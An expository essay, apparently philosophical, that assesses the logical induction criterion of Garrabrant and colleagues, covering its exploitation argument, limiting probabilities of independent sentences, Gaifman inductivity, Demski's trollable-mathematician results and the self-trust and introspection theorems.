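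Stricter standards tend to end up requiring omniscience, as Skipper and Bjerring also show. Suppose that a reasoner must accept whatever follows by one obvious step from what it already accepts. Every proof is a chain of obvious steps, so the reasoner must accept every theorem. *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* uses the same fact to present the argument that a perfectly rational person would be logically omniscient. Anyone persuaded by that argument will reject premise 3, or accept it only as a rule for people who are not fully rational. The criterion does not lead to omniscience in this way, because it requires only that no efficient trader can profit without limit from the steps the reasoner has yet to take, not that the reasoner take any particular step on any particular day.

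Pettigrew gives a different account of what limited reasoners are responsible for knowing. A student who has just learned about truth tables may reasonably doubt Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, and become more confident as each of the table's four rows comes out true. A teacher who has worked through a simple law many times has no such excuse for doubting it. Pettigrew's rule, based on a theorem of I. J. Good, is that people ought to work out a logical fact when the expected benefit outweighs the effort of the reasoning. What someone ought to know therefore depends on their skills and on what is at stake. The logical induction criterion requires a reasoner, regardless of skills or stakes, to learn every pattern that an efficient trader could exploit, including patterns in sentences that nobody will ever care about.

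Premise 3 also leaves open what should count as efficient. The forum post *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* calls the choice of polynomial time "rather arbitrary" and proves a theorem that supports this. One can make a new market from any logical inductor by keeping only its prices for days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where each number is the square of the one before, and renumbering those days 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. If the deductive process is thinned out in the same way, even traders that run in exponential time cannot exploit the new market. A day has no fixed length in the theory, so the strength of the traders depends partly on how one counts days.

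### Reasoners that must out-compute their critics

The argument is meant for reasoners with limited computing power, but LIA uses far more computation each day than the traders that fail to exploit it. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time of logical inductors "abysmal".

A better algorithm could narrow this gap but not close it. If a market computes its prices in polynomial time, an efficient trader can run the market's program to find each price in advance. For each day, there is a sentence that is true exactly when its price that day is below 50 cents. The trader computes the price, then buys one share if the sentence is true and sells one if it is false. It gains at least 50 cents when the sentence is proved or disproved. The continuity rule allows this trade because the order is a fixed number computed beforehand. If the trader waits for each bet to be settled before placing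 another, it never risks more than a dollar, and its profits are unlimited. Therefore, no polynomial-time reasoner can satisfy the criterion.

The argument has a serious problem. It would count a reasoner limited to polynomial-time calculations as irrational for failing to meet a criterion it cannot meet. A reasoner powerful enough to meet the criterion learns only how to withstand weaker critics. The argument also doesn't show someone with an hour to think about a conjecture how to use that hour well.

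The reply is that the class of traders can be changed. Garrabrant and colleagues write that their method would work just as well with traders limited to linear time. A polynomial-time reasoner might then satisfy a version of the criterion with weaker traders.

This removes the impossibility but replaces one criterion with a family of criteria. With no traders at all, every market passes, so whether a reasoner counts as rational depends on which traders are allowed, and the argument does not settle that. A natural choice would be the strongest class of traders that a reasoner with given resources could withstand. Defining that class precisely would require knowing how a logical inductor's running time trades off against the speed at which its prices settle, which the 2016 paper leaves open. In the LessWrong discussion *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, one participant responds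 to a comparison of LIA with a bot that writes by generating every possible string of characters. The participant argues that efficient counterparts of LIA should exist for some large natural class of problems, but concedes that none are known yet.

### One record of proofs

A trader's net worth depends on what the deductive process has released, so whether beliefs meet the criterion depends on one particular record of proofs. This is fair to some extent, because nobody should be judged on evidence they have not received.

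Pettigrew makes a similar allowance, but one that depends on what the individual person has noticed. Suppose that C is the sentence "A or B", and that someone has not yet looked at its form. For that person, all eight ways of making A, B and C true or false are still possible, and any probabilities are acceptable. Once the person notices the form, four of the eight are no longer possible, and C must be at least as probable as each of A and B. The plausible worlds in the logical induction criterion exclude those four from the first day, whatever the reasoner has noticed.

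Judging beliefs against the record so far also means that correct beliefs can fail the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their framework also applies outside mathematics, and that the deductive process could report the bits of a webcam image. Suppose the webcam feed is endless and a market, by a lucky guess, prices every true sentence about its bits at $1 and every false one at $0 from the first day. The market's prices are never wrong, but it fails the criterion because a trader can sell $1 tickets and take free ones on bits that the process has not yet reported, betting on more of them each day. The trader can lose nothing, and its greatest possible gain across the plausible worlds grows without limit, although it never actually gains anything. The market may deserve criticism for being certain without evidence, but it hardly loses money through bad beliefs.

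The criterion also applies to one market and one record, so a market can satisfy it even if the method that produced the market would fail on a different record. LIA would not fail in this way, because it works with any deductive process.

### The argument from consequences

The second argument is that the criterion is a short condition that implies ten desiderata people had listed for other reasons, so it probably captures something the ten have in common. This argument does not depend on any view about betting. Garrabrant and colleagues explain informally why the criterion implies so much. If prices fail to reflect a pattern that some polynomial-time method can identify, a trader can use that method to exploit the market. A logical inductor must therefore learn the pattern.

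This explanation makes the result less surprising, but it also means that the ten desiderata are not independent pieces of evidence. Someone who doubts that exploitability matters could accept all the theorems and still ask for a desideratum that does not reduce to avoiding exploitation.

The comparison with probability theory is also inexact. Beliefs avoid Dutch books if and only if they obey the laws of probability. *Logical Induction* proves only that markets meeting the criterion satisfy the ten desiderata. Its theorems leave open whether a market could satisfy all ten and still be exploitable.

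Garrabrant and colleagues also had some freedom in turning informal desiderata into theorems. They acknowledge that the desideratum about learning statistical patterns is difficult to state formally, and cite two earlier attempts, both involving members of the same group. An obvious formal version of self-trust says that a reasoner who learns that it will later give a claim a probability above p should give it at least p now. Logical inductors do not satisfy this. The group argues that no good reasoner should, because some sentences refer to the reasoner's own future probabilities, and proves a weaker version instead. They may well be right, but satisfying a desideratum revised in this way is weaker evidence for the criterion than satisfying one fixed in advance.

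Philosophers also disagree about what belongs on the list. Non-dogmatism resembles regularity, the principle that no coherent hypothesis should have probability zero. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, objects that only logically omniscient agents could follow this principle, so it is a poor model of humility for humans. Logical inductors are non-dogmatic only in the limit. On any given day, LIA assigns probability zero to all but finitely many sentences.

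LIA clearly fails three desiderata: Gaifman inductivity, efficiency, and decision rationality. The first should not count against it, because no computable reasoner can have both Gaifman inductivity and coherence in the limit. The other two concern the sensible use of limited resources, where the argument from exploitation is also weakest.

Even if the criterion implied every desideratum, that would not show that it is sufficient or necessary for good reasoning. One could add an arbitrary requirement to the criterion, such as that the market price "1+1=2" at 3 cents on the first day. The new condition would imply the same ten desiderata, because it includes the criterion. Rejecting the extra requirement because it is pointless and makes the condition longer would mean relying on simplicity as well as on consequences, and the argument would then need some account of how to weigh the two.

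### Carnap's standards

Rudolf Carnap gave such an account in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with an exact one, and held that an explication is more or less satisfactory rather than true or false. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful, and as simple as the other three requirements allow. A logical concept is fruitful if it can be used to state many theorems.

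The criterion is exact, because once the deductive process and the class of traders are fixed, every market either satisfies it or does not. It is also clearly fruitful, and the argument from consequences shows this more convincingly than it shows that the definition is correct.

The criterion's simplicity is debatable. It fits into one sentence, but only for a reader who already knows what markets, traders and plausible worlds are, and those definitions are much longer than the axioms of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their rules for traders' formulas as "somewhat arbitrary". They needed continuous formulas that a program can write out in polynomial time and that can identify many kinds of mispricing, but other rules would also have met these requirements.

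The criterion does worst on similarity. People usually judge reasoning at a particular moment, as with the student halfway through a truth table, whereas the criterion applies to an infinite sequence of days and permits any prices on the first million. Carnap allowed an explication to depart from ordinary usage, as zoologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish. They could justify the change because the narrower category supports more generalisations about animals. The theorems about logical inductors would have to justify the criterion's departure in a similar way, but nearly all of them are about the long run.

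## Sentences that can be neither proved nor refuted

A deductive process for PA never proves or refutes a sentence that is independent of PA, but a market must still price it every day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for every sentence converges to a limit, and that these limits, its limiting beliefs, are coherent. Every independent sentence therefore has a definite probability in the limit.

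### What the probability could mean

An independent sentence is true in some of the worlds that agree with everything PA will ever prove and false in the rest. Coherent limiting beliefs divide a total weight of 1 among these worlds, and the probability of a sentence is the combined weight of the worlds in which it is true. This gives a way to interpret the price of a ticket on an independent sentence, which cannot be a forecast of a payment because the ticket never pays out.

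This reading fits Euclid's fifth postulate, which is independent of the other four. The postulate holds in flat geometry and fails in hyperbolic geometry, so it is neither true nor false until someone specifies the geometry. The reading fits "PA is consistent" less well. That sentence means that no finite series of steps leads from PA's axioms to a contradiction, and most people would call it simply true or false.

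The sentence's probability also affects how the reasoner's other beliefs would change if someone adopted the sentence as a new axiom. The probability must be above 0 for such an update, because Bayes' theorem can never raise a probability from 0.

### Why the price cannot settle at 0 or 1

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a theory does not refute φ, the limiting probability of φ is above 0, and that if the theory does not prove φ, the limiting probability is below 1. This result makes precise the sixth desideratum, non-dogmatism.

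The proof uses a trader with one dollar. The trader spends up to 50 cents on a share of φ when the price falls below 50 cents, up to 25 cents on another when it falls below 25, up to 12.5 cents on a third when it falls below 12.5, and so on. Since 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … adds up to 100, it never spends more than its dollar. If the price went to 0, the trader would keep buying forever. After ten purchases, it would be at least $9 ahead in any world where φ is true, and this minimum would rise by $1 with each further purchase. Because the theory never refutes φ, some such world is plausible every day. The trader's possible gains would therefore have no limit, and it would exploit the market. A trader that buys not-φ in the same way prevents the price of φ from going to $1.

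If φ is independent, this trader never receives any money. The proof therefore relies on counting gains that exist only in plausible worlds, which is the most questionable part of the definition of exploitation.

However, there is a good reason to count hypothetical payments as well as actual ones. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) describes a set of beliefs that is coherent but completely dogmatic. The reasoner goes through all sentences in a fixed order and accepts each one unless PA and the sentences accepted so far refute it, in which case the reasoner accepts its negation. The resulting beliefs assign probability 1 or 0 to every sentence, and a program can approximate them by revising its guesses as it finds more proofs. They include certainty about every independent sentence, often only because of the order of the list. The reasoner never has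 to make an actual payment because of this certainty, so a criterion that counted only actual payments would allow it.

### Infinitely many axioms, and simple sentences

A reasoner can be non-dogmatic about single sentences and still have unreasonable beliefs about whole theories. ZFC, the standard theory of sets, has infinitely many axioms. If a reasoner gave each axiom a probability of 50%, independently of the others, the first twenty together would have a probability below one in a million, and the whole theory would have a probability of zero.

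Uniform non-dogmatism rules this out. For any list of sentences that a program can generate and that are jointly consistent with the theory, there is some ε > 0 such that every sentence on the list has a limiting probability of at least ε. If the nth sentence is the conjunction of the first n axioms of ZFC, the theorem gives ZFC as a whole a positive probability, provided that ZFC is consistent.

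The proof uses a series of traders. Trader k buys up to k + 1 shares of sentences on the list, paying less than 1/(k + 1) dollars for each. It spends at most a dollar, and if it completes its purchases and all the sentences are true, it gains at least $k. If no suitable ε existed, prices would fall low enough for every trader to complete its purchases. A single trader could then copy traders 2, 8, 24, 64 and so on, scaling their purchases by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. It would risk at most a dollar in total, but in worlds where the whole list is true, the copies would gain at least $1, $2, $3, $4 and so on.

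A related theorem sets a minimum that depends on how simple a sentence is. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ on some fixed universal computer. For every logical inductor there is a constant C above 0 such that

P∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ)) if the theory does not refute φ, and

P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)) if the theory does not prove φ,

where P∞ is the limiting probability. Each extra bit of complexity halves the minimum. Garrabrant and colleagues call these the Occam bounds, after the principle that simpler hypotheses deserve more credence. In practice the bounds say little about any particular sentence, because C may be tiny and no program can compute κ in general.

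### Comparison with an ideal predictor

Independent sentences can also stand for observations. We can add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … to the language, with no axioms about them, and let bₙ be true if the nth bit of a data stream is 1. The limiting beliefs then give a probability to every finite string of bits. Garrabrant and colleagues compare these probabilities with the universal semimeasure, the basis of Solomonoff's ideal predictor.

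A semimeasure gives each finite string a weight between 0 and 1 that is at least the sum of the weights of its two one-bit extensions. In an ordinary probability distribution, the weight would equal that sum. A semimeasure allows the sum to be smaller because a program may print a few bits and then run forever without printing another. A universal semimeasure M can be defined by running a universal computer on a program made of random coin tosses, where M(σ) is the chance that the output begins with the string σ. M gives the most weight to patterns that a short program can produce.

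The theorem guarantees that P∞(σ) ≥ C × M(σ) for every string σ, with a single constant C above 0. If C were 1/1,000, for example, P∞ would give every string at least a thousandth of the weight that M gives it. P∞'s total error, on the usual logarithmic measure, would then exceed M's by at most about 10 bits, however long the data stream.

The universal semimeasure M does not dominate P∞ in return. By uniform non-dogmatism, P∞ assigns positive probability to the set of streams that encode a consistent extension of PA that decides every sentence. M assigns this set a weight of 0. If the weight were positive, a program could find a finite opening after which nearly all the remaining weight was on such streams, then decide each sentence by a weighted majority vote. This would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do in all cases. For this reason, conditioning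 M on more axioms of PA each day would not produce a good reasoner about arithmetic. The joint probability of the axioms would go to 0, and the conditional probabilities could behave badly.

### Adding an axiom

The probability of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. Garrabrant and colleagues cap this ratio at 100% because early prices can push it higher. For example, if "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents on day 17 and ψ costs 1 cent, the uncapped ratio is 1,200%. They prove that the sequence of daily conditional prices is a logical inductor over the original theory with ψ added as an axiom. The same holds for an infinite list of new axioms if a program can generate the list efficiently. Conditioning a logical inductor over pure logic on PA's axioms therefore gives a logical inductor over PA.

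The main step in the proof turns a bet at conditional prices into a bet at the original prices. Suppose ψ costs 50 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 20 cents. The conditional price of φ is the ratio of the two, 20/50, or 40 cents. A trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" for 20 cents and sells 0.4 shares of ψ for the same amount. If ψ is false, the trader gains and loses nothing. If ψ is true, the trader gains 60 cents when φ is true and loses 40 when it is false, as if it had bought φ for 40 cents. A trader that could exploit the conditional prices could therefore exploit the original market. The argument needs uniform non-dogmatism, because the ratio would become useless if the price of the new axioms (here ψ) went to 0.

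### Generalising from instances

Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that the probability of "for every x, ψ(x)" should equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n instances are all true. This is the formal version of desideratum 13, Gaifman inductivity.

The condition allows evidence to confirm general claims, which is why Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, want it for a reasoner that learns from experience. If a general claim starts with a probability of 10%, then by Bayes' theorem its probability after n confirmed instances is 10% divided by the prior probability of those instances. If that prior probability falls towards 10% as n grows, confidence in the claim approaches certainty. If it levels off at 20%, confidence never rises above one half, even after every instance has turned out true. The extra 10% is the probability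 of worlds in which the claim holds for every number anyone can write down but fails for something else.

A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic (PA) can assign limiting probability 1 to every instance of a general statement but less than 1 to the statement itself. The consistency of PA is an example. For each n, PA can prove by a finite search that no proof of n or fewer symbols ends in a contradiction, so each of these instances has limiting probability 1. The general statement that PA is consistent is true, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA cannot prove it. Its limiting probability is therefore below 1, because logical inductors are non-dogmatic, which means they assign limiting probability 1 only to sentences the theory can prove.

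The remaining probability goes to worlds with non-standard numbers. PA's axioms do not exclude extra "numbers" larger than all of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and in some worlds one of these encodes a "proof" of a contradiction. A search through ordinary proofs will never find this "proof", so the deductive process never produces evidence against these worlds.

For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor's price on day n for "no proof of f(n) or fewer symbols ends in a contradiction" approaches $1 as n increases, usually long before anyone could finish the search. The same is true of proofs in ZFC or any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. But the price of the claim that all such searches will fail converges to a value below $1.

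### Why no program can do better on every sentence

Mercier and colleagues show that a reasoner satisfying both coherence and Gaifman inductivity must give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. PA proves every true sentence that a finite calculation can settle and refutes every false one, so coherence gives these sentences the correct probabilities. The same holds for a sentence that puts "for every x" in front of one of these. If all its instances are true, any finite number of them together has probability 1, and by Gaifman inductivity the general sentence does too. If an instance is false, the general sentence implies that instance, which has probability 0, so the general sentence must also have probability 0. A "there is an x" sentence is the negation of a "for every x" sentence, so its probability is also correct. Repeating these steps extends the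 result to sentences with any number of quantifiers.

Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. With such a formula, one could construct a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. Arithmetic can describe any program, including one that computes prices. If a program's prices converged to the probabilities just described, the formula "from some day on, the price of this sentence stays above 50 cents" would pick out exactly the true sentences, which Tarski's theorem rules out. So no program can have limiting beliefs that are both coherent and Gaifman inductive.

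This argument applies Gaifman's condition to sentences of every complexity. In 2013, at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved a stronger result that needs the condition only for the simplest general claims. These are the Π₁ sentences, which say that every number passes some test that a finite calculation can carry out. As MIRI's *New report* (2014) summarises the result, if a computable reasoner approaches certainty about every true Π₁ sentence and meets some plausible coherence conditions, it must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π₂ sentences, and so become nearly certain that they are false. A Π₂ sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that …", as in the twin prime conjecture that beyond every number there is another pair of primes 2 apart. Garrabrant and colleagues note that this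 result rules out any computable approximation to the probabilities that Hutter and colleagues propose.

### A fault in the criterion or a limit on everyone?

For general claims taken all together, this limitation applies to every computable reasoner. Giving up Gaifman's condition is also the natural response. Mercier and colleagues show that coherent beliefs that violate the condition can be the limit of a computable process, as a logical inductor's are, but can never be computed directly. They write that for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile," and they are not very satisfied with the result because nobody can tell at any stage how close the current guess is to the limit.

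However, the impossibility results do not justify doubt about any particular sentence. A reasoner can be certain that PA is consistent by adopting that sentence as an axiom, and conditioning a logical inductor on it gives a logical inductor over the larger theory. The new inductor will be uncertain whether the larger theory is consistent. One can add the larger theory's consistency as another axiom, but no program can list all the true Π₁ sentences and no false ones, so some true ones will always be missing.

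A mathematician may be certain that PA is consistent because its axioms are plainly true of the whole numbers. Like the lucky guesses about the webcam, the mathematician's beliefs fail the criterion relative to a process that lists only the theorems of PA, but they may pass relative to one that also lists "PA is consistent". The criterion does not specify which assumptions a good reasoner should make.

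Even if certainty is too much to ask, a good reasoner who has watched every search for a contradiction fail should presumably be very confident that PA is consistent. This objection is harder to answer than the demand for certainty, because no impossibility result rules out a probability of 99.9%, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about finite searches does not make the limiting probability even "particularly high".

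### Trolling a Bayesian mathematician

A more traditional approach starts with a computable prior and conditions on each theorem as someone proves it. Demski shows in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that an adversary can manipulate such a reasoner just by choosing which theorems to prove and in what order. The version for ordinary conditioning, which is mainly due to Garrabrant, assumes only that the prior respects truth tables and gives no theorem a probability of 0.

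Suppose the adversary, or troll, wants to lower the probability of a sentence x.

1. The troll finds a theorem t that the reasoner considers no more than 50% likely if x is true. One must exist. Otherwise the reasoner's probabilities given x would separate all theorems from all refutable sentences, which no program can do.
2. The troll proves "if x then t". This is a theorem because t is.
3. The reasoner rules out the cases in which x is true and t is false. These made up at least half the probability of x, while the probability of not-x loses nothing. The odds on x fall by at least half.

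If x starts at 50% and t has a 40% chance given x, "x and t" has a probability of 20%. Once "x and not t" is ruled out, the probability of x falls to 20/70, or about 29%. Halving even odds ten times would bring them below one in a thousand. The troll can raise the probability of x again by doing the same to not-x, and it can keep moving the reasoner's probability up and down for as long as x remains unsettled.

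Each update looks sensible in isolation. Demski compares it to learning that the axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the same size. Learning this may reasonably lower someone's confidence in the axiom. But every sentence has endless surprising consequences, and the reasoner doesn't account for how the troll selects them. Demski worries less about actual trolls than about mathematicians who mislead themselves through the order in which they find proofs. The errors also affect sentences that someone will later prove or refute. A follow-up post, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, argues that trolling is fairly easy, since a troll with little computing power can use theorems that shift the odds by less than half.

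A logical inductor's prices converge for any deductive process, including one designed to mislead. A price that kept swinging between 30 and 70 cents would let a trader buy low and sell high forever. A logical inductor is not strictly Bayesian, because it does not learn theorems by conditioning a fixed prior on them.

Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a Bayesian reasoner, found by Sam Eisenstat, whose probabilities also converge. Every sentence S has a positive weight μ(S), and the weights add up to 1. The reasoner assumes that it is shown true sentences one at a time. Each is drawn at random according to these weights, and draws that contradict earlier sentences by truth tables alone are skipped. When a sentence is proved, the reasoner conditions both on its truth and on its having come next. Until S is settled, it could be the next sentence shown, so its probability is at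 least μ(S). Not-S could also come next, so the probability of S is at most 1 − μ(not-S). The probabilities converge to limits that do not depend on the order of the proofs, and these limits are coherent if the reasoner is eventually shown every theorem.

The protection is weak for most sentences. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn version of the argument, points out that only finitely many sentences can have a weight above any given level. Fewer than a hundred can have more than 1%, so a troll may still be able to push almost any other sentence from below 1% to above 99% and back before its probability settles. The reasoner also never learns that it faces a troll, because it goes on expecting random announcements whatever it has seen. Demski still called logical induction "the gold standard" for logical uncertainty in 2018. Eisenstat's reasoner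 does show that Bayesian updating can be compatible with convergence, provided that the reasoner models how it comes to see each proof. Its beliefs are computable and become coherent, so they cannot be Gaifman inductive either.

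## Beliefs about its own present and future beliefs

Arithmetic can describe the program that computes a logical inductor's prices, so the market contains sentences such as "the price of φ on day 1,000 is above 70 cents". The inductor has to price these sentences like any others.

A good reasoner needs sensible beliefs about its own present and future beliefs. A mathematician deciding whether to spend another week on a conjecture must have some idea of how useful that week of thought would be. Anyone who uses a conclusion from last month without rechecking it trusts their earlier reasoning. But the standard ways of making this trust precise lead to paradoxes.

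### Löb's theorem and the liar

A reasoner that accepts only what PA proves can rely on whatever it will prove later only if it accepts the principle "if PA proves φ, then φ" for each sentence φ. Martin Löb showed that PA proves this principle for a given φ only if it already proves φ. When φ is "0=1", the principle is equivalent to the consistency of PA, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for PA is a special case.

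Adding the principle as a new axiom for every φ does not solve the problem. As the LessWrong post *escaping the loebian obstacle* explains, the resulting larger theory proves the principle for PA but not for itself. A reasoner that uses the larger theory can trust reasoners that use PA, but it still can't trust itself.

Probabilities have their own version of the liar paradox, the puzzle about "this sentence is false". Gödel's method of constructing self-referential sentences gives, for each day n, a sentence χₙ for which PA proves

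χₙ if and only if the price of χₙ on day n is below 50 cents.

Suppose a coherent reasoner knows its own prices exactly, and χₙ is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents. If the reasoner prices χₙ below 50 cents, it is certain that χₙ is true and should price it at $1. If it prices χₙ at 50 cents or more, it is certain that χₙ is false and should price it at zero. Every price leads to a contradiction, so no reasoner can both be coherent and know its own prices exactly.

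### Knowing today's prices

Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the contradiction by giving up a little precision. Their introspection theorem concerns an efficiently computable list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, …, with bounds aₙ and bₙ that a trader could work out from the prices so far. Choose any efficiently computable margins δₙ that are positive and shrink to 0. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that on every day n:

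- if Pₙ(φₙ) is between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is outside the range from aₙ − δₙ to bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

Suppose the bounds are 60 and 70 cents and the margin is one cent, on a day late enough for the error to be small. The claim "φ costs between 60 and 70 cents today" must cost almost a dollar if φ costs 65 cents, and almost nothing if φ costs 75 cents. If φ costs 60.5 cents, the theorem does not constrain the claim's price. These unconstrained gaps around the bounds become narrower but never close, which allows for paradoxical sentences.

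The proof works because a trader's formula can use today's prices as inputs. The deductive process may need years to prove what φ cost today, because it has to retrace the whole computation of the price. A trader can immediately buy a true claim about that price if the claim is too cheap, then wait for the deductive process to prove it. A market that kept misjudging its own prices would lose money to this trader without limit.

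The guarantee covers a pattern of sentences over many days, so a logical inductor may be quite wrong about a particular price on a particular day. With fixed bounds, the claims about prices also form an efficiently computable list, so the theorem applies to them too. A logical inductor therefore also learns accurate beliefs about its beliefs about its prices, and so on for any fixed number of levels, though each level has its own error.

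### "My price today is below 50 cents"

The abrupt trader described earlier, which buys below 50 cents and sells otherwise, would gain at least 50 cents on χₙ every day. Moving the price closer to the threshold does not prevent this, since the trader gains 50.01 cents at a price of 49.99 cents and 50 cents at a price of exactly 50. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that a market can have accurate beliefs about itself only if something like the continuity rule for traders applies.

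With continuous traders, the price of χₙ on day n tends to 50 cents as n grows. More generally, for any threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, if the nth sentence is true exactly when its price on day n is below p, that price tends to p.

To see why, suppose that χₙ cost less than 49 cents on infinitely many days. It would be true on each of those days, so a trader could buy it and gain at least 51 cents a share. By waiting for each proof before buying again, the trader would keep its risk small while its profits grew without limit. If the price were above 51 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could profit in the same way by selling. The same argument works for any other gap around 50 cents, such as 49.9 to 50.1.

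Continuous traders place very small orders when the price is near 50 cents. The smoothed trader described earlier buys a hundredth of a share at 49.99 cents and gains about half a cent. It gains a hundredth of that at 49.9999 cents. A trader with a steeper formula would gain more at the same price, but the market can keep each trader's total winnings finite by moving the price closer to 50 cents as steeper traders join.

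### Is the 50-cent price a belief?

Garrabrant and colleagues use a story to argue that 50 cents expresses an opinion about χₙ and is not just the price at which buying and selling balance. A friend with a precise brain scanner asks how likely you think it is that "you will assign probability <80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow". Becoming confident of the claim would make it false, and becoming doubtful would make it true, so your opinion ends up so close to 80% that you cannot tell which side the scanner will find it on. On this account, the price reflects real uncertainty about one's own beliefs, because introspection is not precise enough to settle the question.

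The long-run record supports this account. With a threshold of 80 cents, the fraction of sentences so far that are true keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80%, and no efficient method can reliably identify days when the price is too high or too low. Once the deductive process proves or disproves an old sentence, its price moves to $1 or $0, as it should for an ordinary belief.

However, with the 80-cent threshold, the logical induction criterion also conflicts with accuracy. If the price is just under 80 cents, the sentence is true and the squared error is about 0.04, but at exactly 80 cents the sentence is false and the squared error is 0.64. A reasoner would therefore be most accurate if it kept its price just under 80 cents every day. A logical inductor can't do this, because every sentence would then be true and a trader could keep buying them at that price for a profit. Over stretches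 in which four in five of the sentences are true, the inductor's average squared error is about 0.16, four times as large.

This is probably not a fault in the criterion. A reasoner that always priced the sentence just under 80 cents could tell that the price was below the threshold, and therefore that the sentence was true, yet it would never be more than 80% sure of it. It would hold that opinion because of the opinion's effects, which is more like choosing an action than judging evidence.

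The price of the reversed sentence, "my price today is above 50 cents", is harder to defend. A price near $1 makes the sentence true and a price near zero makes it false, so no trader can profit by betting against either price. The criterion allows both, and details of the algorithm, such as how much weight each trader gets, determine which one results. The resulting belief will be correct, but the price is only an equilibrium, because the reasoner had no evidence for the belief beforehand.

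### Expecting no drift

To state what a reasoner expects of its future prices, one needs expected values as well as probabilities. Let X be a number between 0 and 1 that a formula of arithmetic picks out uniquely, such as a future price, or the number that is 1 if the twin prime conjecture is true and 0 otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues define the reasoner's expected value for X on day n as

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n−1)/n")].

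On day 4, for example, prices of $1, 80 cents, 50 cents and 10 cents for the four claims give an expected value of 0.6. The more familiar method, multiplying each possible value by its probability and adding the results, could give a total above 1, because an inexperienced reasoner might put high probability on several incompatible values at once.

Let f(n) be a later day that a program can work out in time polynomial in f(n), such as n + 1 or 2^n. Writing ≈ for a difference that shrinks to 0 as n grows, the theorems are as follows:

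- Expected future expectations: Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ("E_f(n)(Xₙ)").
- No expected net update: Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ("P_f(n)(φₙ)").

For any efficiently computable list of numbers Xₙ or sentences φₙ, today's estimate equals the estimate that the reasoner expects to have later. If the reasoner thinks that φ is equally likely to cost 90 or 30 cents next year, φ should cost about 60 cents now. A trader could profit from a market that repeatedly broke this rule. If φ were priced too low, the trader could buy φ, sell a ticket that pays whatever φ will cost on a later day f(n), and close both positions at nearly equal prices on that day.

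For a classical Bayesian, the same rule follows from the laws of probability. A detective who knows that tomorrow's evidence will prove Miss Scarlet's guilt should already believe that she is guilty. A logical inductor can also change its beliefs by computing for longer, without new evidence from the world, and the theorems cover those changes too.

### Trusting later beliefs

A reasoner can expect its opinions to stay the same on average and still have no reason to trust its future opinions. Suppose it plans to toss a fair coin tomorrow and move its price for φ from 60 cents to either 90 or 30, depending on the result. The expected price is still 60 cents, but the change will not reflect any new information about φ.

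The self-trust theorem excludes this. It uses a soft switch, Ind_δ(x > p), which is 0 when x is at most p, rises steadily to 1 as x goes from p to p + δ, and stays at 1 after that. For any efficiently computable list of sentences φₙ and positive widths δₙ, and any probabilities pₙ that a trader could work out from the prices so far,

Eₙ("1(φₙ) × Ind_δₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)") ≳ pₙ × Eₙ("Ind_δₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)").

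Here 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false, and ≳ means that the left side falls short of the right by at most an amount that shrinks to 0. Dividing both sides by the expected value of the switch shows, roughly, that conditional on later being more than 95% confident of φ, the reasoner now gives φ a probability of at least about 95%, even if φ currently seems unlikely. The reasoner therefore expects its confident later beliefs to be right at least about as often as their confidence implies.

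The division works only if the expected value of the switch does not shrink towards 0. If the reasoner considers its later confidence less and less likely as n grows, the error can exceed the other terms, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

The switch has to be soft because of paradoxical sentences. Let φₙ be true exactly when its price on day f(n) is below 50 cents. If that price is 50 cents or more, φₙ is false, so a logical inductor learns to give a probability near 0 to φₙ being true and its later price being 50 cents or more, and it is right not to defer to its later self here. Given only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it gives φₙ a probability of about one half.

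Desideratum 11 asked for more than calibration, since a good reasoner should expect its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones. This follows from another theorem in the paper:

Eₙ("Xₙ × w_f(n)") ≈ Eₙ("E_f(n)(Xₙ) × w_f(n)"),

where the weight w_f(n) is any number from 0 to 1 that a trader could compute from the prices up to day f(n). Let p be today's price of φ, q its later price, and x its truth value. Using q as the weight gives E(xq) ≈ E(q²), and a little algebra then gives

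E(x − p)² − E(x − q)² ≈ E(q²) − p².

The right side is the variance of the later price, which is never negative, so the reasoner never expects further thinking to increase its squared error. In the example with 90 and 30 cents, the expected squared error is 0.24 today and 0.15 next year. The difference, 0.09, is the variance of next year's price.

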